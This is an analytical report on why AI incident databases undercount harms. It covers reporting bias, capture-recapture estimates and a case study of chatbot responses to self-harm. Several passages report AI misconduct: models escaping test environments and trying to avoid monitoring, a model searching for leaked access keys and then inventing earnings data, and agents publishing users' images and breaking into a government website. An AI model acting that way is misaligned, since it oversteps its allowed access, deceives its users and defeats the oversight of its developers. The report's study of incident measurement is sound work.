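A person who loses their savings to a cloned voice on the phone soon knows about it, but a job applicant whom a program ranks too low gets the same email as the other rejected applicants. Unfair scoring often becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions, and outsiders rarely have the data to do this.

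A roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) covers incidents 1471 to 1618, which editors added between May and July. Only five of these, about 3%, come under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, including job-applicant scoring and rent-setting. The low share is consistent with under-reporting but does not prove it, because nobody knows how many such harms occurred.

Harmful private conversations are also hard to detect. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about four million conversations with American users. Their search of the AIID for the same year found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The two figures count different things, since most of the conversations probably didn't end in an injury, and the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. But the gap between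 them shows how little of this behaviour outsiders see unless somebody gets hurt.

Harms are also less likely to be recorded when people do not know that AI was involved. A family that receives a letter demanding repayment of benefits cannot tell from it whether a risk model or a clerk picked out their file. Deepfakes are much easier to connect with AI, because people can recognise a fake video of an actor as the work of AI without knowing who made it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, 9.4% of the 962 incidents have no known developer or deployer, and 80% of those involve deepfakes. An unidentified scoring model leaves no comparable evidence that AI was used, which may be why so few of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involve other harms.

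### Records that stay inside organisations

The most detailed records of what an AI system did are usually in a company's own logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They point out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. If an agent makes a purchase its user never authorised, its reasoning and browser history may be the only records that explain why.

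Some harms leave hardly any record. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, said that fake nude images of more than 30 girls had circulated in group chats. Police could not recover any of the images. The case still reached the AIID because parents organised meetings and a 14-year-old and her mother went to Washington to press for new laws. A similar case might have left no public record if the girls' families had less time or fewer contacts.

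The companies involved rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed under 2% of incidents (33 of 1,901) in filings with the US securities regulator, where they must report what matters to investors. This is not the share of incidents that companies acknowledge anywhere, because it excludes blog posts, press statements and companies that don't file with the regulator, such as OpenAI.

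*From Incidents to Insights* examined 163 reports that the AIID's editors had tagged as responses to incidents. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. The rest were mostly answers to journalists or reactions from other people, such as parents and lawmakers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's denial can block or delay information that regulators, courts and the public need. The paper classifies published responses and does not measure the delay.

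All these studies start from incidents that were already public. A company has even less reason to mention an incident that no outsider knows about.

Reporting laws do little to change which harms reach the databases. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and neither requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

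Voluntary disclosure can be slow. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six incidents in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. The company now plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days, but it still decides which cases count as straightforward.

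### Who submits reports to the AIID

By the time the AIID held 1,460 incidents, it had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932, or 84%, came from 123 named contributors. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. The named contributors average 40 submissions each, but most have submitted only one, while a handful have submitted hundreds. The most active are current or former editors.

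The interests of a few people can shape the data. *From Incidents to Insights* counts seven incidents in which police used ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. It warns that the apparent focus on police technology may be due to the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. Someone who treated the counts as a measure of prevalence might conclude that gunfire detection is an especially common source of harm.

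The number of articles attached to an incident is just as hard to interpret. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. A long list of sources may mean that the story was big, or that the submitter had more time to search.

The articles are almost all in English. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to search local outlets and regulators' notices, and to use search terms in other languages, where they can. Some contributors already use translation tools. These steps help with stories that a local newspaper has covered, but not with harms in countries where journalists cannot safely write about the government's software.

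The OECD's monitor uses a program instead of volunteers to select articles. But it also relies on the news, so combining it with the AIID cannot add a harm that no journalist covered.

### What the definitions exclude

Editors exclude some well-documented events at the last stage. Under the AIID's guide, they normally leave out routine service outages, model errors that stay inside testing, and broad claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. If a study found that a program had wrongly rejected thousands of benefit claims but identified no particular case or episode, editors would normally file it as an issue rather than an incident. The incident count can therefore omit statistical studies of this kind, which are often the best evidence of a widespread harm.

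Definitions also matter for the largest published number of AI incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, counts episodes in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a closed test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. It includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. In some tests, staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm.

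The total also depends on how many tests a company runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, the same model would produce 150 "incidents" in 10,000 runs and 15,000 in a million.

Dividing the AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents by the tens of thousands of episodes would not give a recording rate, because most of the episodes would not qualify for the AIID. Some probably would, such as those in which OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and broke into an Australian government website. People outside the company learned of these only through disclosures that September, and they cannot tell how many similar cases are among the episodes still under investigation.

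### How small differences turn 10% into 85%

Suppose AI-assisted fraud harms 1,000 people in one year and automated systems wrongly deny benefits to 9,000. Fraud accounts for 10% of these harms. The table follows both groups through the six stages, using invented but plausible percentages.

| Stage | Fraud: share that passes | Fraud: cases left | Denials: share that passes | Denials: cases left |
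|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 9,000 |
| Detection | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| Attribution | 50% | 500 | 20% | 900 |
| Recording | 80% | 400 | 50% | 450 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 200 | 20% | 90 |
| Capture | 25% | 50 | 10% | 9 |
| Scope | 100% | 50 | 100% | 9 |

The database holds 5% of the fraud cases and 0.1% of the wrongful denials. Fraud makes up 50 of the 59 records, or 85%. A fraud case is at most 2.5 times as likely as a wrongful denial to pass any single stage, but it is 50 times as likely to pass all six.

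Two coders could classify all 59 records correctly, with a kappa of 1, and still report that 85% of them are fraud. Collecting more records in the same way would not help. With enough new contributors to double both capture rates, the database would hold 100 fraud cases and 18 denials, and fraud would still make up 85%. Effort helps most when it goes to the harms that are hardest to find. If the database doubled the capture rate only for denials, perhaps by asking welfare lawyers for cases, fraud's share would fall to 74%.

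The calculation works for any two kinds of harm:

ratio among records = true ratio × (chance of recording the first ÷ chance of recording the second)

Here the true ratio is 1 to 9, and the chances of being recorded are 5% and 0.1%. The first chance is 50 times the second, so the ratio in the database is 50 to 9. The distortion depends only on how the two chances compare, so a database could hold a tiny fraction of all harms and still show the right shares, provided that the fraction was the same for every kind.

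### Why recorded harms look severe

Uneven reporting also distorts the share of harms that appear severe. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 harms are severe, and that 2% of severe harms reach the database but only 0.1% of minor ones. The database then holds 20 severe harms and nine minor ones. Even if coders classify every record correctly, severe harms make up 69% of the records, although they are only 10% of all harms.

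In CSET's first set of 100 annotated incidents, at most seven were at the two highest severity levels. If severe harms were 20 times as likely as milder ones to reach the database, as in the example, their true share would be at most about 0.4%. Nobody has measured that ratio for AI, so this calculation only illustrates how much the estimate depends on it.

Severe harms may be no more likely than minor ones to reach the databases. A chatbot's offensive joke may spread around the world while harming hardly anyone, and governments may keep quiet about incidents linked to terrorism. Journalists also look for novel or entertaining stories, and neither quality has much to do with how badly people were hurt.

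Selection can also distort comparisons between types of system. Reporters may write about almost any embarrassing chatbot answer but cover a benefits system only when a claimant dies or a minister resigns. Chatbot harms would then look frequent and mild in the records, while harms from benefits systems would look rare and grave. A ranking by average severity would place benefits systems above chatbots even if the typical harm from each were equally serious.

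### How much goes unreported in medicine

Medicine has measured under-reporting for decades, and many harms go unreported even where staff have an official channel for reports. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for harmful drug reactions, which made it possible to check how many had also reached the official reporting system. The median estimate of the share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

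In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to reach the authorities. If severe harms were four times as likely to be recorded, rather than 20 times, they would make up 31% of the records in the example above, still three times their true share. But in five hospital studies, 95% of the more serious reactions also went unreported.

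Even very severe harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The chance of a report seems to depend at least as much on local reporting habits as on how ill the patient was.

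Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records. The first was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. The second was an automated search of the codes hospitals assign at discharge. The third was a chart review, in which trained reviewers looked for warning signs, such as an abnormal test result or an antidote, and a physician then confirmed whether the patient had suffered harm.

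| Method | Harmful events found |
|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 |
| Search of discharge codes | 35 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 |

Of the four voluntary reports, two involved longer hospital stays and two involved permanent injuries. None involved a death, although the other methods found several. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety and won outside recognition for it. They were large referral centres, and the records come from a single month in 2004, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Voluntary systems aim mainly at serious events, which explains why they missed many minor ones but not why they missed the deaths.

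AI incident databases probably miss an even larger share of harms than drug-reaction databases do, because a doctor who reports a drug reaction has examined the patient, whereas most people who submit an AI incident have only read about it. This is an argument by analogy, so it doesn't justify dividing an AI incident count by 6% to get the true total.

### How this differs from publication bias

People who review medical studies usually worry about *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers or journals to be more likely to publish studies with striking or welcome results. Authors can also leave unwelcome results out of a paper they publish. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, 27.1% of a sample of trial reports from six leading medical journals gave no information on severe adverse events.

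When a study's results go unpublished, the researchers still know them. An entry in a trial register or an old protocol may show that the study took place, and reviewers can write to the researchers for the missing figures. A wrongly denied benefit claim has no register entry, and possibly nobody, including the claimant, knows that anything went wrong.

The usual statistical checks for publication bias do not work on incident records. Many of them test whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which would suggest that small studies with dull results are missing, but incident records have no effects to compare. A review of AI incidents can suffer from both reporting bias and publication bias, since journals may also prefer AI papers with alarming results. Correcting for publication bias would still leave the reporting bias in the records.

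### What a selective archive is still good for

Drug regulators still collect reports of adverse reactions, though they know that only a small share of reactions are reported to them. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains that these reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that never appeared in trials. A regulator can start investigating a reaction without knowing how common it is.

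The same reply works for AI incidents. The Kenwood alert shows that gun-detection software can mistake a bag of crisps for a weapon, and that armed police can arrive even after someone has cancelled the alert. Both points hold whether the databases contain half of all false alerts or one in ten thousand. A school considering such software has good reason to ask how staff will learn that an alert has been cancelled.

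An empty search result is weak evidence that a harm has not occurred, although one documented case can show that the harm is possible. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to take a lack of records as evidence that a country or sector has no incidents. If each case of some harm has a 0.1% chance of reaching the database, independently of the others, the chance that the database contains none of 1,000 cases is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

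*From Incidents to Insights* accepts that the AIID is a poor sample of AI harms and instead uses it to study how people react to the incidents it does contain. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, for example, the company published a blog post. When a different Microsoft incident harmed an organisation, the company launched an official investigation within a month. The paper finds tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do.

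This avoids any claim about how common the harms are, but it doesn't avoid selection altogether, because the response to an incident is often what makes it public. Many wrongful arrests may reach the newspapers only when the victim sues. An archive built from newspapers would then contain mostly cases in which the victim sued, and anyone using it to estimate how often wrongly arrested people sue would get far too high a figure.

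## Can the number of missing incidents be estimated?

Nobody appears to have searched for AI harms in general the way medical researchers searched for unreported drug reactions. But a method called *capture-recapture* can sometimes use two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many events are on neither list.

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions other uses, such as estimating how many faults a piece of software contains or how many articles exist on a topic.

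With incident databases, a match between two entries takes the place of a tag. The basic formula is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*:

estimated total = entries on list A × entries on list B ÷ entries on both

Suppose list A has 1,000 incidents, list B has 800, and 400 are on both. Half of B's incidents are also on A, so A should contain about half of all incidents. The estimated total is 1,000 × 800 ÷ 400 = 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,400 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 600 on neither.

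The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none. *Chapman's version* corrects for this:

estimated total = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1

It makes almost no difference to the example. With lists of ten and eight incidents and four in common, though, it gives 18.8 instead of 20. The usual variance for Chapman's version is

variance = (A + 1) × (B + 1) × (A − both) × (B − both) ÷ ((both + 1)² × (both + 2))

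For the lists of 1,000 and 800, this gives a 95% interval from about 1,890 to 2,105.

### Four assumptions

The calculation works if four conditions hold:

1. Both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents.
2. Every match is correct, and no match is missing.
3. Getting onto one list does not change an incident's chance of getting onto the other.
4. Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

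Researchers can keep the set of incidents partly constant by choosing a past year and downloading both databases on the same day. Differences in scope are harder to deal with. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AIAAIC Repository also emphasises job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. An entry's absence from the AIID does not mean the editors missed it if they would never accept it as an incident. If 200 of the 800 entries on list B were outside the AIID's scope, and none of them matched an entry on A, the estimate should be 1,000 × 600 ÷ 400 = 1,500, not 2,000.

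Matching errors also change the result. If a team overlooks 40 of the 400 matches, the estimated total rises to 2,222, and the estimated number of missing incidents rises from 600 to 782. Allmendinger and colleagues keep entries separate when a match is uncertain, so their rule would tend to make the estimate too high.

The AIID and AIAAIC are probably not independent. *From Incidents to Insights* points out that both collect mainly from news and trade media. Their editors can also read each other's entries, and copying would make both lists look more complete than they are. Suppose list B's editors had copied 200 of their 800 entries from list A. Without the copies, B would have 600 entries, of which 200 are also on A, and the estimate would be 3,000.

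### When only some harms make the news

The most troublesome assumption is that every harm has the same chance of being recorded. Suppose there are 10,000 harms, of which 1,000 are newsworthy. Each newsworthy harm has an 80% chance of entering each database, and each of the other 9,000 has a 2% chance. Each database then holds about 800 newsworthy harms and 180 others, or 980 in total. The two databases share about 640 newsworthy harms and four others. The estimate is 980 × 980 ÷ 644, or roughly 1,490, when the true number is 10,000.

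List A contains 9.8% of all harms but about 66% of those on list B. The overlap is large because both lists consist mostly of newsworthy harms, even though neither database copied from the other. Taking 66% as A's share of all harms, as one normally would, makes the estimated total far too low. The estimate also looks very precise, with a 95% interval of about 1,450 to 1,530 harms.

The size of the error follows from a simple ratio:

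estimate ÷ true total = average chance for A × average chance for B ÷ average of the two chances multiplied together

Here the ratio is 0.098 × 0.098 ÷ 0.0644, or about 0.15. The ratio is below 1 whenever the harms that are easy for one database to find tend to be easy for the other. In that case, if the other assumptions hold, one can treat the estimate as a minimum. But the two lists already contain 1,316 different harms, so a minimum of 1,490 adds very little.

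One remedy is to estimate each kind of harm separately. For the newsworthy harms this gives 800 × 800 ÷ 640 = 1,000, which is correct. For the quiet ones, the estimate depends on so few matches that a single matching error can change it by thousands. Three matches give 10,800, and four give 8,100. Researchers would also have to know beforehand which harms were quiet, and no grouping can help with harms that have no chance of reaching either list.

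*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses such groups, dividing incidents by period or region. It records the number of deaths in each known incident and which reporting systems captured it, then estimates both the missing incidents and the missing deaths. An AI study would likewise need to estimate missing harm separately from missing incidents, since missing one benefits scandal leaves out far more harm than missing one false gun alert.

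A third list can help too. With three lists, statisticians can allow for a link between any two of them, and the usual estimate of what all three missed is

missing = on all three × only A × only B × only C ÷ (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

A third press-based database with the same 80% and 2% chances would raise the estimated total from 1,490 to about 3,460, which is still only about a third of the true total. The formula assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong whether or not a harm is on the third. Nobody can test this assumption from the lists, because it concerns harms that are on none of them.

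### How much do the databases overlap?

No one seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents, and even counts of the overlap between databases are scarce. The best available figure comes from *SoK*, a survey of safety and security incidents (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024). *SoK* merged the AIID, AIAAIC and two smaller databases, kept 648 entries that seemed relevant, and had 442 left after removing duplicates.

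They don't give the overlap for each pair of databases, so nobody can make a proper estimate from these numbers. As a rough illustration, suppose the 648 entries had come from just two lists with 206 incidents in common, making 442 distinct incidents. The estimated total would be highest if the lists were equally long, at 324 × 324 ÷ 206, or about 510. The databases would then have missed only 68 of the world's AI safety and security incidents in ten years, which is hard to believe.

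May and colleagues also say that most of the AIID's 632 entries at the time were among AIAAIC's 1,294. If 90% of the AIID's entries were also in AIAAIC, the method would imply that AIAAIC held 90% of all AI incidents. A more likely explanation for the overlap is that both databases recorded the stories that journalists had covered.

Allmendinger and colleagues' more recent total of 2,872 incidents for the AIID and AIAAIC combined is not enough for an estimate, because it is consistent with very different overlaps between the two databases. Two lists of 1,600 incidents would share 328 and imply a total of about 7,800, while two lists of 2,000 would share 1,128 and imply about 3,550. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor, but did not remove duplicates between the databases. A team that does remove them could help later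 researchers by publishing how many incidents it found in each combination of databases.

For cyberattacks there is a more detailed count. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 reported attacks involving AI by 17 November 2026. Two or more independent publishers had reported 57 of them, and one had reported 201. The site knew of the other 31 only through an incident database. The small number with several publishers suggests that many attacks had none. The statistician Anne Chao devised a minimum for such data:

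missing ≥ (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

This gives 201² ÷ (2 × 57), or about 354 attacks that no publisher reported, and more if three or more publishers reported some of the 57. But the formula assumes that several publishers could have noticed each attack. A model developer sees mainly the misuse of its own model, and a security firm sees mainly attacks on its own customers. Many attacks may have had only one possible publisher, so 354 could be too high.

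### Counting the actions that no log recorded

The closest published test in AI is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from agents' logs. Unlike people who study incident databases, Theodoro knew the true total, because a separate program counted every action.

The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system with two logs, one kept by the software that sent the agents' requests and the other by the software that received them. Theodoro simultaneously shut down the relays that carried the two logs and restarted them later, so both logs lost records. A third source showed the end results, such as changed data and sent messages. It was also incomplete, because about 40% of the actions left no trace there, for instance when an agent later undid them.

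The estimate used the actions recorded in either log as one list and the end result as the other. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 valid runs. Counting the 23 discarded runs as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90%, and the test no longer shows that the method reached its 90% target. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only ten of the 277 runs, because the logs had lost many of the same actions and each therefore looked nearly complete when compared with the other.

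Two press-based databases are in much the same position as those two logs. Evidence of another kind made the estimate work, but even then it was fragile. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that were invisible in the end result. With a fifth more losses of this kind, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was hardly wider than before. Hospital records used as a second source would have a similar problem if journalists mostly covered AI harms that put people in hospital.

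In Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time in both test environments when records carried an exact identifier. When the program matched actions by their effects instead, this fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other, because the program sometimes paired different actions that had the same effect. Incident databases share few exact identifiers beyond links to articles, so matching incidents across them relies mostly on similar descriptions.

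### What a second source needs

A second source can be small, as long as it is about as likely to include a harm that isn't newsworthy as one that is. The table uses the same 10,000 harms to compare a second press database with a source that includes a random 10% of them.

| | Second press database | Source that finds a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the first database | 980 | 980 |
| Harms in the second source | 980 | 1,000 |
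| Harms in both | 644 | 98 |
| Estimated total | About 1,490 | 10,000 |
| 95% interval | 1,450 to 1,530 | 8,200 to 11,700 |

The first database is as skewed as before, but the estimate is now correct. The interval is wider because it depends on only 98 matches. Hospital chart reviews use the same principle, because reviewers read a patient's file whether or not anyone has complained.

Crash reports are a good candidate for estimating how many incidents are missing. AI incident databases rely largely on reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, which CSET calls citizen reporting, whereas mandatory reports come from the companies involved. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been in use shortly before impact, and it published data from the reports. Mengesha and colleagues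 place crash filings in their strongest class of evidence.

A researcher could search the AIID for the crashes in a random sample of 200 of these reports. If it contained six of them, the database would hold about 3% of reportable crashes, with an interval from roughly 1% to 6%. The figure would not apply to chatbots or benefit systems, whose harms reach the press in other ways. Crash reports are also incomplete, because carmakers that rely on customers' complaints learn of fewer crashes than those whose vehicles transmit crash data.

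Victim surveys can reach people who never contacted a journalist or a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining survey rates with census figures to estimate how many people encounter scams that use cloned voices. This method works best for common harms that victims recognise. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people in a country of 50 million finds ten victims of such a scam. The estimate is 50,000 victims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24,000 to 92,000. If one unaffected person in a thousand mistakenly answers "yes", all ten reports could be errors. A survey also cannot count people who never learned that a program had wrongly rejected their application.

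Company logs can cover incidents that nobody reported. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Reviewers could then examine a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody had complained about. They would often need other evidence, because a log may show that a system rejected a claim without showing whether the claim was valid.

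Totals published by platforms are less useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, considers user notices under EU platform law, reports to an American child-protection centre, and the number of accounts that Anthropic has banned. All three depend on how much companies invest in detection, and several users may send notices about the same content. A total also does not show which cases are already in an incident database, so the two sources cannot be matched case by case.

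Financial filings describe individual cases, but Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents already in the databases. Their comparison shows the overlap but not how many incidents appear only in filings, so it can't be used to estimate the number of missing incidents. Filings would also be a skewed second list, because companies write them for investors.

The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor. These could reveal incidents that no newspaper covered. To estimate how many incidents are missing, the OECD would need to record where each incident came from and keep the sources separate, because adding the new cases to the total would hide the overlap between sources.

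### Reports that only regulators see

Legal duties to report AI incidents could provide a list that depends less on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in May 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports. The definition of a "serious incident" also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

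California's SB 53 covers an even narrower range of incidents. A wrongful arrest or an unfair credit score would not normally be reportable, so even complete reports under that law would not help estimate how many such harms the databases miss.

A regulator could estimate the databases' coverage without making these reports public. It would match its confidential reports to the AIID and publish three numbers: incidents in both, incidents only in the reports, and incidents only in the AIID that the law should have covered. Companies might still be more likely to report an incident once a journalist has called, which would make the overlap too large. The regulator could check for this by publishing separate figures for reports that arrived before the first news article.

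## Can incident counts be turned into rates and trends?

Suppose 40 of a town's 100,000 residents lose money to a cloned-voice phone scam in one year, and a database records two of the cases. The *count* is two. *Incidence* is the number of new cases in a population over a period, here 40 per 100,000 residents per year. *Prevalence* is the share of people affected at a given time. If 120 residents have ever lost money this way, the prevalence of past victims is 120 per 100,000. A *rate* of harm per exposure divides the cases by the opportunities for harm. If scammers made 8,000 such calls during the year, the rate is 5 per 1,000 calls.

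These numbers can move in different directions. If scammers make twice as many calls the next year and residents are half as likely to fall for each one, the rate per call halves and incidence stays the same. Prevalence rises, because new victims join the old ones. The incident count could rise or fall, since it also depends on whether a journalist hears about the cases. Even with the total number of incidents, which capture-recapture tries to estimate, nobody can calculate the rate per call without knowing the number of calls.

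Since the number of records is the product of exposure, harm per exposure and the chance that a harm enters the database, it can double because any one of the three doubled, or because all three changed:

| | Uses of the system | Harm per use | Chance of entering the database | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year, if people use it more | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100 |
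| Second year, if it is more dangerous | 1 million | 2 in 1,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, if the press covers it more | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if all three change | 5 million | 1 in 2,000 | 4% | 100 |

In the last row, the system has become twice as safe per use, even though the number of records has doubled and the number of people harmed has risen from 1,000 to 2,500.

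Researchers disagree about what such counts can show. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that analysing many incidents together can reveal historical trends, and that extrapolating these trends can give insight into future ones. But anyone who extrapolates a count assumes that the product of all three factors will keep changing as before. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures of AI agents, warns that none of its own counts estimates incidence or prevalence, because media attention, regulation, adoption and researchers' tools change over time. It also gives a malware campaign one record regardless of how many victims it had.

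### Asking a question that has a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate exposure and harm separately. They begin with a question in a fixed format called SORT, which has four parts:

- the *subject*, meaning who or what is at risk;
- the *opportunity*, meaning what exposes the subject to the harm;
- the *risk event*, meaning the harm to be counted;
- the *timeframe*.

The question then reads: among these subjects with this opportunity, how many risk events occur per period? The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. Four tiers describe the evidence for each estimate:

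1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with mandatory crash filings.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources, known as proxies.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

Harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. If exposure is falling, harm is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when it is falling too. Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates.

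Rates are easiest to calculate for driverless cars, because companies must report crashes. The US road-safety regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

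The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated by scaling up the mileage of the largest operator, Waymo, using the average of two guesses at its share of the total, 49% and 68%. The rate would be about 4.4 with the first guess alone and about 7.5 with the second. Both are below 9.4, so the direction of the trend is the same with either guess.

Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for several other harms. Nobody knows how many cyberattacks criminals attempt, because attackers do not report their failures. In one annual survey of data breaches, the number at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the number across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to changes in which organisations contributed data, and concluded that they could not determine a trend.

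### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

Their main case is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year have the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. The risk event is a bad response, whether or not anyone is injured.

The incident databases are of little help in measuring trends. As described earlier, a language model found two harms in the AI Incident Database's two matching records for 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 in the 12 for 2025. Two composite reports account for nearly all of this apparent rise of at least 5,000-fold, and three of the other records describe safety tests.

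Mengesha and colleagues treat these figures as agreeing in direction with their main estimate. But their own procedure rules out drawing a trend from the database when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 has only two.

The main estimate uses proxies and takes three steps:

1. *Users.* ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were American. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
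2. *Conversations at risk.* OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. *Bad responses.* From OpenAI's test results, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

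The share of at-risk conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%, a relative drop of about 44%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating, with medium confidence.

The 33% is roughly an average weighted by use. Because use grew during the year, about 45% of the 2025 conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in the next two months and 35% in the last three. The weighted average is 0.45 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.35 × 8%, or about 34%. So the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results, the rise in the total comes almost entirely from growth in users, and neither depends on records of people who were hurt.

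### How much depends on one company's figures?

OpenAI ran the tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, so chatbots may do better in ordinary conversations than they did in the tests. If the tests exaggerated the share of bad responses by the same factor throughout, the 44% fall would still be correct, but the figure of 4 million would be too high.

The size of the improvement also varies between tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with the company's rules in suicide-related responses rose from 77% to 91%, close to the last two figures in the estimate. But KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that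 clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found only 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older model GPT-4o. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the reduction had been 52% from August onwards, the average for 2025 would be about 43%, and harm per conversation would have fallen by 29% instead of 44%.

The strongest assumption is that every other chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. If ChatGPT handled 65% of the conversations at risk in 2025 and all its competitors stayed at 60% undesirable responses, the combined figure would be 0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60%, which is also about 43%. Even if every response from the competitors had been undesirable in 2025, the combined figure would be 57%, slightly below the 60% of the year before. So if OpenAI's figures are right and all chatbots started at 60%, the combined rate fell regardless of how the competitors' chatbots responded in 2025.

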